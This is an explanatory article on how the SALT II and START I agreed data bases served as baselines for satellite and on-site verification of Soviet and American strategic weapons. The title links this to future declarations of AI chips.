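# Agreed data bases in SALT II and START I as baselines for satellite checking, and what AI chip declarations could borrow from them

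## What is an agreed data base, and why did satellite monitoring need one?

An agreed data base is a list of weapons that the parties to an arms control treaty exchange and accept as the starting point for counting. The United States and the Soviet Union drew up two for their long-range nuclear forces, one in 1979 for the treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II) and one in 1991 for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). Each side already watched the other's missile fields by satellite and made its own count, and the lists added the other side's count of its own weapons.

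A limit on any countable object is hard to enforce if the parties have never agreed how many exist when the limit takes effect. Agreed data bases addressed this problem, which a limit on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, would also face.

President Jimmy Carter and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. The Soviet Union did not ratify it either (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II*, 2022). Both governments promised to observe its limits anyway, but President Ronald Reagan dropped the American promise in May 1986, citing Soviet violations (*Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). The two governments signed START I in 1991, months before the Soviet Union broke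 up. It entered into force in December 1994 and expired in December 2009.

### The weapons and the unit of count

The treaties covered three kinds of "strategic" weapons, meaning those with which one superpower could strike the other's homeland. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from land. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (SALT II, 1979) set their minimum range at 5,500 kilometers, roughly the shortest distance between the two countries' continental territories. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are fired from tubes in a submarine's hull. The third kind was heavy bombers, for which the negotiators named aircraft types, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95.

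Missiles were counted mainly by launcher, meaning the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a missile is fired. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the joint body that handled compliance, explained why in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said American planning shifted around 1966 from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because satellites and other technical systems could monitor launchers more easily. A silo is a large, fixed hole in the ground with a road leading to it, while a crew can store a missile in a shed or move it by rail at night.

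Counting launchers was convenient, but it left out spare missiles in storage and did not establish the number of warheads. By the early 1970s the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each with its own target. A silo holding one warhead could therefore look the same from above as a silo holding ten.

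### National technical means

Governments use the term "national technical means" for their own monitoring tools, operated from outside the other side's territory. The term is deliberately vague, and no SALT text defined it. *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a top-secret study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the government released only in 2025, uses it to mean reconnaissance satellites and a few large ground radars. The word "technical" implied that spies were excluded. Soviet negotiators had introduced the idea in November 1961 as an alternative to on-site inspection, at first for a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. In 1970 they explained informally that it did not cover espionage, giving the U-2 spy plane as an example of espionage.

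Satellites made the bargain workable. The United States first recovered useful photographs from orbit in August 1960. Within about a year, according to Perry, cameras that could distinguish objects some six meters across had shown how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had and where they were. By 1970, cameras could distinguish objects about 45 centimeters across. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued as early as 1965 that satellites could be used to verify a limit on launchers. The president agreed by 1967, but the Central Intelligence Agency and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not yet.

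The limits of satellite monitoring shaped what the agreements covered. American officials in the late 1960s widely assumed that nobody could reliably count mobile launchers from space. In the first SALT negotiations, the United States refused to include MIRVs because it believed national technical means could not verify a limit on them. The Soviet side rejected every proposal for on-site inspection, so the negotiators were left with limits on fixed launchers.

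### The 1972 freeze without a list

The first SALT talks produced the *Interim Agreement*, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It was to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller agreement. Article V required each side not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment, though neither had to change its current construction practices. Article I barred both from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972.

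Article I contains no number. An agreed statement let each side finish the silos already under active construction, so the ceiling was the number of silos finished or in progress at signature. Among later accounts, the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical account from a conservative think tank, gives the same figures as approximate. A State Department narrative, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, reports that Soviet ICBMs rose to only about 1,500 during the talks. Unfinished silos probably account for much of the gap, but there was no Soviet declaration to check this against.

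The terms for submarines were firmer. A protocol started from 656 American and 740 Soviet launch tubes and allowed increases to 710 and 950, provided that each additional tube replaced an older launcher. But it still listed only totals and did not name individual boats.

Soviet secrecy partly explains the omission. Graybeal told the senators that Moscow regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving up any of it. Information was also kept secret within the Soviet government. In a transcript at the National Security Archive, a former Soviet ambassador recalled that most of his foreign-policy colleagues did not know the Soviet names for their country's weapons and used the American ones.

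The questions that followed went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met privately in Geneva. The United States brought eight compliance issues to it under the SALT I agreements, and several concerned what the freeze covered. In 1973 American satellites found the Soviet Union digging about 150 new silos in its ICBM fields. If these were launchers, they broke Article I and raised the Soviet total by about nine percent. Soviet representatives said the silos were launch control facilities, the protected posts from which crews fire the missiles. The Heritage Foundation account pointed out that the silos had blow-away doors and the kind of suspension equipment that launchers have. Washington closed the matter in early 1977 on the grounds that the silos were then being used for launch control. A prior list of launchers and control posts would have recorded the Soviet answer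 before anyone asked, though it would not have proved what was inside the silos.

Removals caused a different problem. As new submarines went to sea, the Soviet Union had to dismantle old ICBM launchers in exchange, and it fell behind. In 1976 its representatives admitted, before the Americans raised the issue, that 41 launchers were late. Later that year, the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* covered 67 launchers due for complete dismantling by early October. Analysts judged that at least 39 had been fully dismantled under the agreed procedures. At sites with another 20, the work was essentially done but equipment or parts remained. Photographs could not settle whether those 20 still counted toward the Soviet total, because that depended on the rules. Similarly, the Heritage Foundation reported 64 Soviet missile submarines against a limit of 62,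 while the Carter administration held that the extra boats did not count until they had gone through sea trials.

A list would have done little to settle some of the other disputes. The United States thought the Soviet SS-19 missile was far too big for a "light" ICBM, because it had a volume of about 100 cubic meters and replaced a missile of 69. But the two sides had never agreed on what made a missile heavy. The American delegation had announced its own definition in 1972, the Soviet delegation had declined to accept it, and the disagreement lasted until SALT II. The Soviet Union had complaints too, and the one Graybeal thought legitimate was that American crews had put shelters over Minuteman missile silos, which interfered with Soviet satellite monitoring.

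### Comparing three numbers

With an agreed data base, an analyst can compare three numbers: the owner's declaration, the other side's estimate, and the treaty limit. For Soviet ICBMs under SALT I, an analyst had only the estimate. The Soviet Union made no declaration, and the limit was itself based on an estimate of how many launchers existed in 1972, so any error in the estimate carried over into the limit.

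Suppose that a treaty allows each side 100 launchers. The estimate is a range, since photographs leave some doubt.

| Declared | Estimated | What it suggests first | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94–97 | The declaration is accurate and the owner is within the limit | Both numbers omit the same hidden launchers |
| 90 | 96–98 | The owner has left some launchers out, though the total is still legal | The sides define a launcher differently, or counted on different dates |
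| 95 | 107–110 | The owner is over the limit and has hidden the excess | Analysts have taken decoys or control posts for launchers |
| 95 | 82–85 | The observer's satellites are missing something | The owner has padded the figure to leave room for later additions |
| 110 | 108–111 | The owner admits an excess and has to remove it | The treaty allows time for reductions |

The last row can have an innocent explanation. In SALT II, the Soviet Union openly declared forces totaling 2,504, above the treaty's initial ceiling of 2,400, because the treaty gave it time to reduce them. The fourth row is easy to overlook, but it can be the most useful to an intelligence service because it shows a gap in the service's own coverage.

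A mismatch in the middle rows only starts an inquiry, because analysts first have to check whether the two numbers refer to the same kind of object on the same day. That is why the SALT II data memorandum, in the text from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1979), sorts weapons by treaty category and fixes the count at a particular date. Where the objects were ambiguous, negotiators could agree on a counting rule, a convention that turns something visible into a treaty number. At the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk missile fields, for example, American officials doubted that they could tell launchers for MIRVed missiles from the others. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko insisted that satellites could see the difference, then agreed to count every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed, which removed the mismatch without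 settling whether satellites could tell the launchers apart.

A data base of this kind helps with only one part of monitoring, which is counting weapons. In a February 1978 report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency divided monitoring into counting weapons, measuring quantities such as the payload a missile can lift, and watching for banned activity.

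The same report gives a reason why a government might declare honestly. A chance of detection slightly under 50 percent, which American analysts would call low confidence, would probably look like high risk to a Soviet planner who did not know how much the satellites could see. A declaration adds to that risk, because the government has to commit to a number before learning what the other side has counted. It is uncertain how strong this argument is. The agency was defending a treaty it had helped negotiate, and Perry, writing only a few months earlier, thought that by late 1976 the Soviet Union understood rather well what American photographic satellites could and could not do.

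### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be accurate in every entry and still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a state declares the coordinates of ten silos, and analysts find a silo at each location in satellite images. If the state also has an undeclared silo in a forest 300 kilometers away, checking the ten declared sites will not reveal it. To find it, analysts have to search everywhere else.

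The list still helps analysts indirectly. Because they know what to expect at the ten listed places, they can spend more of their time searching elsewhere. If they find the eleventh silo, its owner cannot easily claim that it was always there and was part of the original total, as the owner could under a freeze that gave no numbers.

Satellites can check completeness better for some weapons than for others. Perry estimated that a new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, and building a silo field requires so much excavation and road construction that satellites rarely miss it. He was much less confident about detecting cruise missiles and mobile ICBMs, which might be deployed without such construction. Factories and training were even harder to monitor by satellite, so early signs of production would probably have to come from intercepted communications, defectors or spies.

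Errors in totals can also cancel out. If analysts miss one of the ten declared silos but count the secret one, they still get ten, which matches the declaration even though it omits a silo. SALT II was open to this error because it used national totals. START I made this less likely by requiring each side to declare its weapons site by site.

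## What did the two sides declare in SALT II?

The SALT II data base fits on one printed page and gives each country's totals in ten categories of weapon. On June 18, 1979, the day Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, the heads of the two delegations, Ralph Earle II of the United States and Viktor Karpov of the Soviet Union, signed a memorandum of understanding with figures as of November 1, 1978. They also exchanged statements with figures as of June 18.

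Strictly speaking, only the memorandum's November figures were an agreed data base. In the memorandum, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces, both governments "agree" that the listed weapons existed on November 1. In the June statements, each government "declares" only its own forces. The negotiators may have chosen a date seven months before the signing because neither side could have checked same-day figures in time.

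The list covers ICBMs, SLBMs, heavy bombers and two weapons that bombers might carry: cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometers and air-to-surface ballistic missiles (ASBMs). A cruise missile is an unmanned guided weapon that flies like an airplane. An ASBM is a ballistic missile with a range of more than 600 kilometers that an aircraft carries.

| Category | US, Nov. 1, 1978 | US, June 18, 1979 | USSR, Nov. 1, 1978 | USSR, June 18, 1979 |
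|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Fixed ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| Launchers of MIRVed SLBMs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| Heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy bombers equipped only for ASBMs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
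| ASBMs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIRVed ASBMs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Adding up the totals

Adding all ten rows would count many weapons more than once, because every launcher of MIRVed missiles also appears in the row for its kind of launcher, and the fixed ICBM launchers also appear in the first row. The overall ceilings applied to the sum of four rows: ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and ASBMs. For the Soviet Union on June 18, that sum was 1,398 + 950 + 156 + 0 = 2,504.

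The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives a ceiling of 2,400 from the treaty's entry into force and 2,250 from January 1, 1981. The Soviet total of 2,504 was 104 above the first ceiling, while the American total of 2,283 (1,054 + 656 + 573) was 117 below it. To meet the second ceiling, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 weapons and the United States 33.

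The three American bombers equipped for cruise missiles are already among the 573 heavy bombers, so they do not raise the total to 2,286. Article II defined such aircraft as heavy bombers, and Article V placed them inside the overall ceiling. The changes in the counts also fit this reading. Between November and June, the number of heavy bombers fell by one while the number equipped for cruise missiles rose from zero to three, as one would expect if the Air Force had refitted aircraft it already owned.

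Inside the overall ceiling, the treaty set three narrower ones.

| What the limit covered | Ceiling | US, June 18, 1979 | USSR, June 18, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, MIRVed ASBMs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles and MIRVed ASBMs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The United States was closest to the limit of 1,200, with room for 154 more launchers, and the Soviet Union was closest to the limit of 820, with room for 212 more.

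The number of Soviet launchers of MIRVed ICBMs rose by 32 in seven and a half months, while the total number of ICBM launchers stayed at 1,398. The Soviet Union was evidently converting existing silos rather than adding new ones. At that pace, a little over four silos a month, it would have reached the limit of 820 in 1983, two years before the treaty was due to expire. The number of launchers of MIRVed SLBMs rose by 16, also with no change in the total. A new submarine could account for this if the Soviet navy retired an equal number of older tubes.

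The Soviet figures also fit the SALT I rule that additional submarine launchers had to replace older launchers. The 950 submarine launchers were 210 more than the 1972 starting figure, and the 1,398 ICBM launchers were 220 fewer than the 1,618 usually given for that year. This is not conclusive, because the 1,618 was an estimate and some of the replaced launchers could have been on old submarines.

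### Soviet resistance to giving numbers

In the first SALT talks, Soviet negotiators treated the size of their own forces as something to bargain over. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, an American negotiator tells Soviet officials that if they like to say they have 48 submarines, "that's your privilege." He offers to start from 48 submarines, or from 740 or even 768 missiles, with different rules about which older submarines to include. Two of his options end at the same totals, 62 submarines and 950 missiles. He also mentions an American formula with no numbers.

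A vague starting point was tolerable while the main rule was that neither side should build more weapons, but SALT II required reductions to a common ceiling of 2,400. A government above that ceiling needed a starting number to work out how many weapons to remove, and the other side needed it to tell when enough had been removed.

The treaty documents do not give the Soviet reasons for accepting the result of the bargaining, so any explanation is partly inference. One likely reason is that the totals revealed little. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 1977 that he expected "a very high degree of confidence" in verifying the limits on overall Soviet numbers and on MIRVed missiles. He also said the agreement would make the Soviet Union dismantle about 300 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and bombers). A few months later, the Arms Control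 and Disarmament Agency put the final ceiling under negotiation between 2,160 and 2,250. These figures imply a Soviet force of roughly 2,460 to 2,550. The Soviet declaration of 2,504, a year and a half after Vance spoke, was in the middle of that range. The comparison is rough, since Vance was rounding and the forces could have changed, but it suggests that the declaration did not surprise Washington.

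Soviet negotiators also gave up some secrecy elsewhere in the treaty by letting it list the Soviet designations of their MIRVed missiles beside the American ones. Americans called the RS-16 the SS-17, for example. The two governments also stated the largest number of warheads, or reentry vehicles, that each type had carried in flight tests. The Soviet figures were four for the RS-16, six for the RS-18, ten for the RS-20 and seven for the submarine-launched RSM-50.

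### The rules behind the numbers

Under Article VI of the 1979 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, weapons counted toward a side's total whether they were operational, in reserve, in storage, mothballed, or under repair or conversion. They stayed in the total until the owner dismantled, destroyed or otherwise removed them under agreed procedures. Without this rule, a government could have moved bombers into storage, subtracted them from its total and brought them back in a crisis.

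Article VI also set when a new weapon entered the count. Submarine launchers counted once the submarine had begun sea trials. A silo being converted for MIRVed missiles counted from when the work first "definitely indicates" that purpose. The silo rule left more room for argument, because the owner would know the purpose well before a satellite could photograph any sign of it.

Some weapons were outside the count:

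- Launchers used only for testing or training did not count toward the overall ceiling. To keep this exemption from growing, the treaty barred any increase of 15 percent or more in their number.
- The United States had 177 old silos for its Atlas and Titan I missiles, which were out of service and partly dismantled. If they had counted, the American total would have been 2,460, above the first ceiling.
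- The Soviet Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, did not count in its existing form.
- The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a type that otherwise counted as a heavy bomber, as aerial tankers. It agreed to alter them within six months of the treaty's entry into force so that satellites could see that they were unable to carry out a bomber's mission.

The treaty's list of heavy bombers did not include the Soviet bomber known in the West as the Backfire. Brezhnev handed Carter a separate written statement about it on June 16 and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. This limited the rate of production, but there was no declared stock to measure it against.

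The negotiators classified MIRVed missiles and their launchers by type. If either side had flight-tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it had also been tested with a single warhead. Once a launcher type had been developed and tested for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted too, except those used for testing and training. A Soviet silo holding an RS-18 with one warhead therefore counted toward the limit of 820. The data base could overstate the number of missiles carrying several warheads, but neither side had to look inside a missile to classify it.

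This rule worked only if analysts could tell launcher types apart, which American officials had doubted at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The negotiators agreed that launchers for MIRVed missiles must look different on the outside from other launchers if they were built, converted or significantly changed after the treaty took effect. Work already under way at signature was exempt, so the benefit would have come slowly.

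### Keeping the list current

Under Article XVII(3), the Standing Consultative Commission was to maintain the data base. At each regular session, the two sides were to notify each other of changes in all ten categories and "consider" them, so a side that doubted a number could raise it then.

The commission already had a routine for exchanging notifications. The sides customarily did so at the start of each session, following procedures the commission had worked out under the 1972 agreements. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979 that the commission was in its sixteenth session. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as its government wanted, and smaller working groups did the drafting.

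SALT II would also have required each side to report, at least twice a year, which weapons it had finished dismantling or converting and which it was still working on. Analysts could then have compared a fall in a total with a specific report of dismantling, and looked for the work in photographs. Some changes would have required their own notice, such as when a navy first installed a new type of MIRVed missile on a submarine.

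Even so, the list would often have been out of date. Fifteen sessions in under seven years is about one every five months. At the pace of early 1979, the Soviet Union would have converted some 20 silos to MIRVed missiles between sessions. An analyst comparing a new photograph with an old total would have had to allow for a difference of that size before treating it as a discrepancy.

None of these reporting duties took legal effect. Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on June 22, 1979, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but under Article XIX the treaty could enter into force only when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification, which they never did. The two sides therefore never had to update the figures at entry into force, as the memorandum promised, or make the reports at each session. The deadlines for removing the 104 excess Soviet weapons, three to six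 months depending on the kind of weapon, also never took effect.

The commission survived because the two governments had created it in a separate agreement in 1972. They could still exchange data there, but SALT II did not legally oblige them to, even though both had made political promises to observe it. Unless they volunteered newer numbers, the baseline stayed at June 18, 1979, and analysts had to estimate later changes themselves, much as they had under SALT I.

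### What the list left out

The data base gave no locations. It gave a total of 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers, but not how many were in each missile field. The treaty named Derazhnya and Pervomaysk because of the counting problem there, and it named each side's ICBM test ranges, such as Tyura-Tam in the Soviet Union and Cape Canaveral in the United States. It did not list the other missile fields, the submarine bases or the bomber bases. American analysts had to compare the total from all their imagery with a single Soviet number, and if the two had differed, they would not have known from the data base where to look.

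The list did not identify individual weapons either. It had no serial numbers, submarine names or breakdown by missile type. Without a breakdown by type, the number of warheads was hard to estimate. The Soviet Union declared 608 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, but the maximum number of warheads tested on its three types ranged from four to ten. At those maximums, the 608 launchers could have held anywhere from 2,432 to 6,080 warheads. The American figure was easier to interpret because the United States had only one type of MIRVed ICBM, the Minuteman III. It had tested the missile with seven warheads but said it had deployed no more than three on each, which gives at most 1,650 for 550 launchers. Heavy ICBMs, the very large missiles that most worried American planners, had no row of their own, although the treaty barred converting launchers for lighter missiles into launchers for heavy ones.

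The data base also left out stored ICBMs and SLBMs, although Article VI mentions arms "in storage," because the treaty counted launchers for these weapons, not missiles. Article IV restricted spares by barring each side from keeping more than one ICBM per launcher at its launch sites, supplying its missile fields with more ICBMs than they normally needed, or developing a system for reloading silos quickly. But neither side had to say how many missiles it had made or where it kept its spares.

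Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, thought this was a basic mistake. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he recalls concluding by the end of 1978 that the two sides were "negotiating on the wrong things," since "launchers don't kill." His objection has some merit, because spare missiles could matter if a country found a way to reload its silos or built launchers in secret. But a declared stock of spares would have been hard to check without on-site inspectors. START I later required each side to declare its stored missiles and let inspectors count them.

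## What did START I make each side declare, site by site?

START I required each side to list its strategic weapons base by base, along with the stored missiles, repair shops and factories that SALT II had left out. The memorandum of understanding containing this list has a preamble, four sections and ten annexes. Its figures were current as of September 1, 1990, and the two governments signed the treaty on July 31, 1991. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, an official American commentary, the negotiators chose the September date to give each side time to study the other's figures before signing.

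The START I data base was "agreed" in a weaker sense than the SALT II one. Including a number in the START I memorandum did not mean the other side accepted it, unless the text specifically said so. Either government could therefore question a figure later. The main exception was the number of warheads that each existing type of missile would count as carrying, which both sides accepted.

### How the memorandum fits together

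| Part | What it lists |
|---|---|
| Section I | Warheads and throw-weight (the payload a missile can lift) counted for each missile type, and warheads counted for bombers |
| Section II | National totals for the treaty's main limits |
| Section III | Missiles that count with fewer warheads than is usual for their type, by base |
| Section IV | Other national totals, such as stored missiles and training launchers |
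| Annexes A, B and C | ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, by base and location |
| Annexes D and E | Missiles at space launch sites, and facilities that a side has closed |
| Annexes F, G and H | Technical data on missiles, bombers and air-launched cruise missiles |
| Annex I | Other lists, such as museum displays, rocket motor plants and entry points for inspectors |
| Annex J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements |

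The national totals in Section II are sums of the entries in Annexes A, B and C, so anyone could check the addition. In the treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists, the definition of a "facility" covers 19 kinds of site, from submarine bases to static displays. Each side had to declare even those that were closed to inspectors.

Empty entries had set meanings. "NONE" meant that a side did not currently have the item, a dash meant that the category did not apply to that side, and a blank meant that the data did not exist yet but would follow. A government that wrote "NONE" made a claim that the other side might later disprove, which would have been harder if the declaration had left the category out.

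### The opening figures

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998) lists 2,450 warheads for American ICBMs in September 1990: 500 on the MX (or Peacekeeper), 1,500 on the Minuteman III and 450 on the Minuteman II. Poseidon submarine missiles accounted for another 1,920, bringing the total to 4,370 before counting the newer Trident missiles. The treaty would eventually allow each side 4,900 warheads on all its ballistic missiles and 6,000 including those on bombers.

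The secondary totals in Section IV were already within the treaty's limits, except for Soviet fixed test launchers. The Soviet Union declared 37 against a limit of 25, so it had to destroy 12 before the treaty entered into force.

The figures were almost a year old when the treaty was signed, so some were already out of date. The Soviet totals included 12 launchers for the SS-N-17 missile, all on one submarine, which the Soviet Union had eliminated before the signing. An analyst who compared the list with a photograph from July 1991 would have found 12 fewer launch tubes than declared, for an innocent reason.

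The date also affected how outsiders read later promises. On October 5, 1991, President Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would reduce to 5,000 countable warheads and take 503 ICBMs off alert. According to a CIA document excerpted by The Black Vault, his statement reflected reductions since the September 1990 data exchange, so it included some missiles the Soviet Union had already deactivated. The dated baseline allowed analysts to separate earlier cuts from new ones.

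### One missile base, item by item

For each ICBM base, Annex A lists the deployed missiles and their launchers, non-deployed missiles (those in storage, transit or repair rather than in an operational launcher), support equipment and related facilities. It includes an entry for Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, an American base for Minuteman missiles in silos.

A Soviet analyst would probably have started with the silos. The entry for Malmstrom gave the number of launchers by missile type, and the location data gave coordinates for each one. An analyst who found an extra silo there could therefore question the count for that base, and not just the national total as under SALT II.

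Each side also had to give the locations of its launch control centers and list silos used for launch control as a separate category. The two sides had argued about this kind of silo in 1973, and now each had to classify its own in advance. The treaty text, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991), also barred both sides from converting these silos into missile launchers.

The Malmstrom entry originally included one silo training launcher for the Minuteman II. In October 1992 the United States and the four Soviet successor states that had joined the treaty corrected this to zero, in an agreement printed with the Federation of American Scientists' *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*. The correction also lowered the total of Minuteman II training launchers from four to three and the total of all American training launchers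 from 11 to 10. Even this small error could have led an analyst to search photographs of Montana for a silo that did not exist.

Satellites were least useful for checking the non-deployed missiles, since crews could keep them indoors. Inspectors could still compare the declared number with what they found in the buildings. Declaring the number also partly addressed Edward Rowny's complaint about SALT II.

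The fullest information about the layout of a base came in its site diagrams, which were scale drawings of declared facilities. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required two for a silo base such as Malmstrom:

- **A simplified diagram of the whole base** showed the position of each silo, the names of the silo groups, and the main roads between them and the maintenance facility.
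- **A detailed diagram of the maintenance facility** showed its boundary and every structure that held declared items. It also had to show other structures that were intended for such items and large enough to hold them, unless their entrances were too small. If a structure was underground, the owner had to mark its entrances and draw its outline.

An analyst could compare the second diagram with a satellite photograph and look for large buildings that the owner had left out. A missing building was only a reason to investigate further, though, because owners did not have to update a diagram whenever they built something. They could wait until inspectors arrived and give them a corrected copy. According to the commentary on Annex J from the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators wanted to reduce the burden of maintaining the diagrams.

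The boundary on a site diagram set where inspectors could go. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* (2002) records that in June 1997 the parties agreed to redraw two of the boundaries around Malmstrom's maintenance facility. Land outside the new lines was no longer open to inspection unless it fell within another inspection site. To keep an owner from putting a building out of inspectors' reach by redrawing a boundary, the parties required agreement in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the START I counterpart of the Standing Consultative Commission, before anyone could exclude a declared structure.

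Finally, the analyst could look up the missile type's dimensions in Annex F. Each side recorded lengths under two meters to the nearest centimeter and longer ones to the nearest ten centimeters. It also supplied black-and-white photographs of each type, taken from the side at the missile's level, with a measuring gauge marked in half-meter bands. The photographs helped inspectors recognize a missile, and an analyst could use the dimensions to judge whether an object in a satellite image was the right size.

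A road-mobile launcher could leave its base, so the treaty assigned each one to a "restricted area" of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers per area. The garages in each area could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. An analyst could count the garages to get an upper limit on the number of launchers based there, even when the launchers were away.

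The entry for a submarine base could include submarines that were not there. Each side listed submarines in overhaul under their home base, even if they were in a shipyard elsewhere. This kept inspectors out of the shipyards, where the navies could not adequately protect sensitive equipment. The United States also listed submarines operating from Holy Loch in Scotland under Charleston, South Carolina. An analyst who counted submarines at the pier could therefore find fewer than the entry listed, without any error or deception.

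### Coordinates to the nearest minute

Both sides generally gave locations to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. At 50 degrees north, this rounding placed a silo within a rectangle about 1.85 kilometers from north to south and 1.2 kilometers from east to west, so its true position was at most about 1.1 kilometers from the stated one.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles gave some locations to the nearest second, which is about 31 meters of latitude. For START I, the Soviet side objected that coordinates more precise than one minute might have military value, presumably for targeting. The two countries also used slightly different models of the earth's surface, which put their coordinates up to 200 meters apart. That discrepancy made little difference at one-minute precision but would have been significant at one second.

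The loss of precision probably mattered less for verification than it might seem. Analysts already had photographs of the missile fields and could measure positions themselves. They mainly needed to match each line in the declaration to a structure on the ground, and a one-kilometer error does not prevent this if only one such structure is nearby.

Coordinates given only in degrees and minutes cause trouble when two similar sites are close together. Annex J therefore required each side to add seconds if two locations within one minute of each other were of the same type or looked the same. Silos in the same group and launch control centers were exempt.

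A side could send a formal query about these and any other ambiguous sites. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required the side asking to name the two locations, give their coordinates and explain why it thought they looked alike. The owner had 15 days to answer and could give either coordinates precise to the second of arc or other information that distinguished the sites.

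Suppose two silos stood 900 meters apart and had the same rounded coordinates, but the owner had declared one as a missile launcher and the other as a control post. If asked which was which, the owner could reply that the control post was the northern one, beside the rail line. This would match each entry to its silo without revealing either position more exactly, but it would not show that the northern silo was really a control post.

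Coordinates and site diagrams stayed confidential, under a separate agreement that the Soviet side had insisted on.

### Attributed warheads

Neither satellites nor a list of silos could show how many warheads were on each missile, so START I assigned each type of missile and bomber a number of "attributed warheads", which could differ from the number it carried. To get its national total, each side multiplied its deployed missiles and bombers of each type by the number attributed to that type and added the results. Article III of the treaty sets out these rules (Federation of American Scientists, *The Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

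For existing types of missile, the negotiators wrote the number of warheads counted for each missile into Section I of the memorandum. For a new type, the number was the most reentry vehicles with which the owner had flight-tested it. If a missile carried out the steps for releasing a warhead during a test but did not release one, that still counted as a release.

A government might still have tested a large missile with one or two warheads and later loaded it with more. For most new types, the treaty therefore set a minimum warhead count based on what the missile could lift. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 90 kilograms would count as carrying at least four warheads (400 ÷ 90 = 4.4), even if its owner had tested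 it with only one.

The treaty also treated every deployed launcher as loaded. If a crew removed a missile from a silo without replacing it, the silo still counted as holding its full number of warheads.

For bombers, by contrast, the rule usually counted fewer warheads than the aircraft were allowed to carry. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although the treaty let them carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight each and were allowed up to 16. Other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead each, however many bombs they carried.

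The American total for January 1, 2009, from the U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, shows how the sum worked.

| Weapon | Number deployed | Warheads attributed to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III ICBM | 550 | Three or fewer | 1,250 |
| Trident I SLBM | 96 | 6 | 576 |
| Trident II SLBM | 336 | 8 | 2,688 |
| B-52 with nuclear cruise missiles | 94 | 10 | 940 |
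| Other B-52, B-1 and B-2 bombers | 122 | 1 | 122 |
| Total | 1,198 | | 5,576 |

At three warheads each, the Minuteman missiles would have counted as 1,650 warheads. The lower figure reflects a provision that let a side reduce the number attributed to some missiles. For example, 350 missiles with three warheads and 200 with one would give 1,250. The United States could not mix numbers at the same base. It also had to destroy the platform that held the warheads on each reduced missile and fit a new one, which made it slower to put the warheads back.

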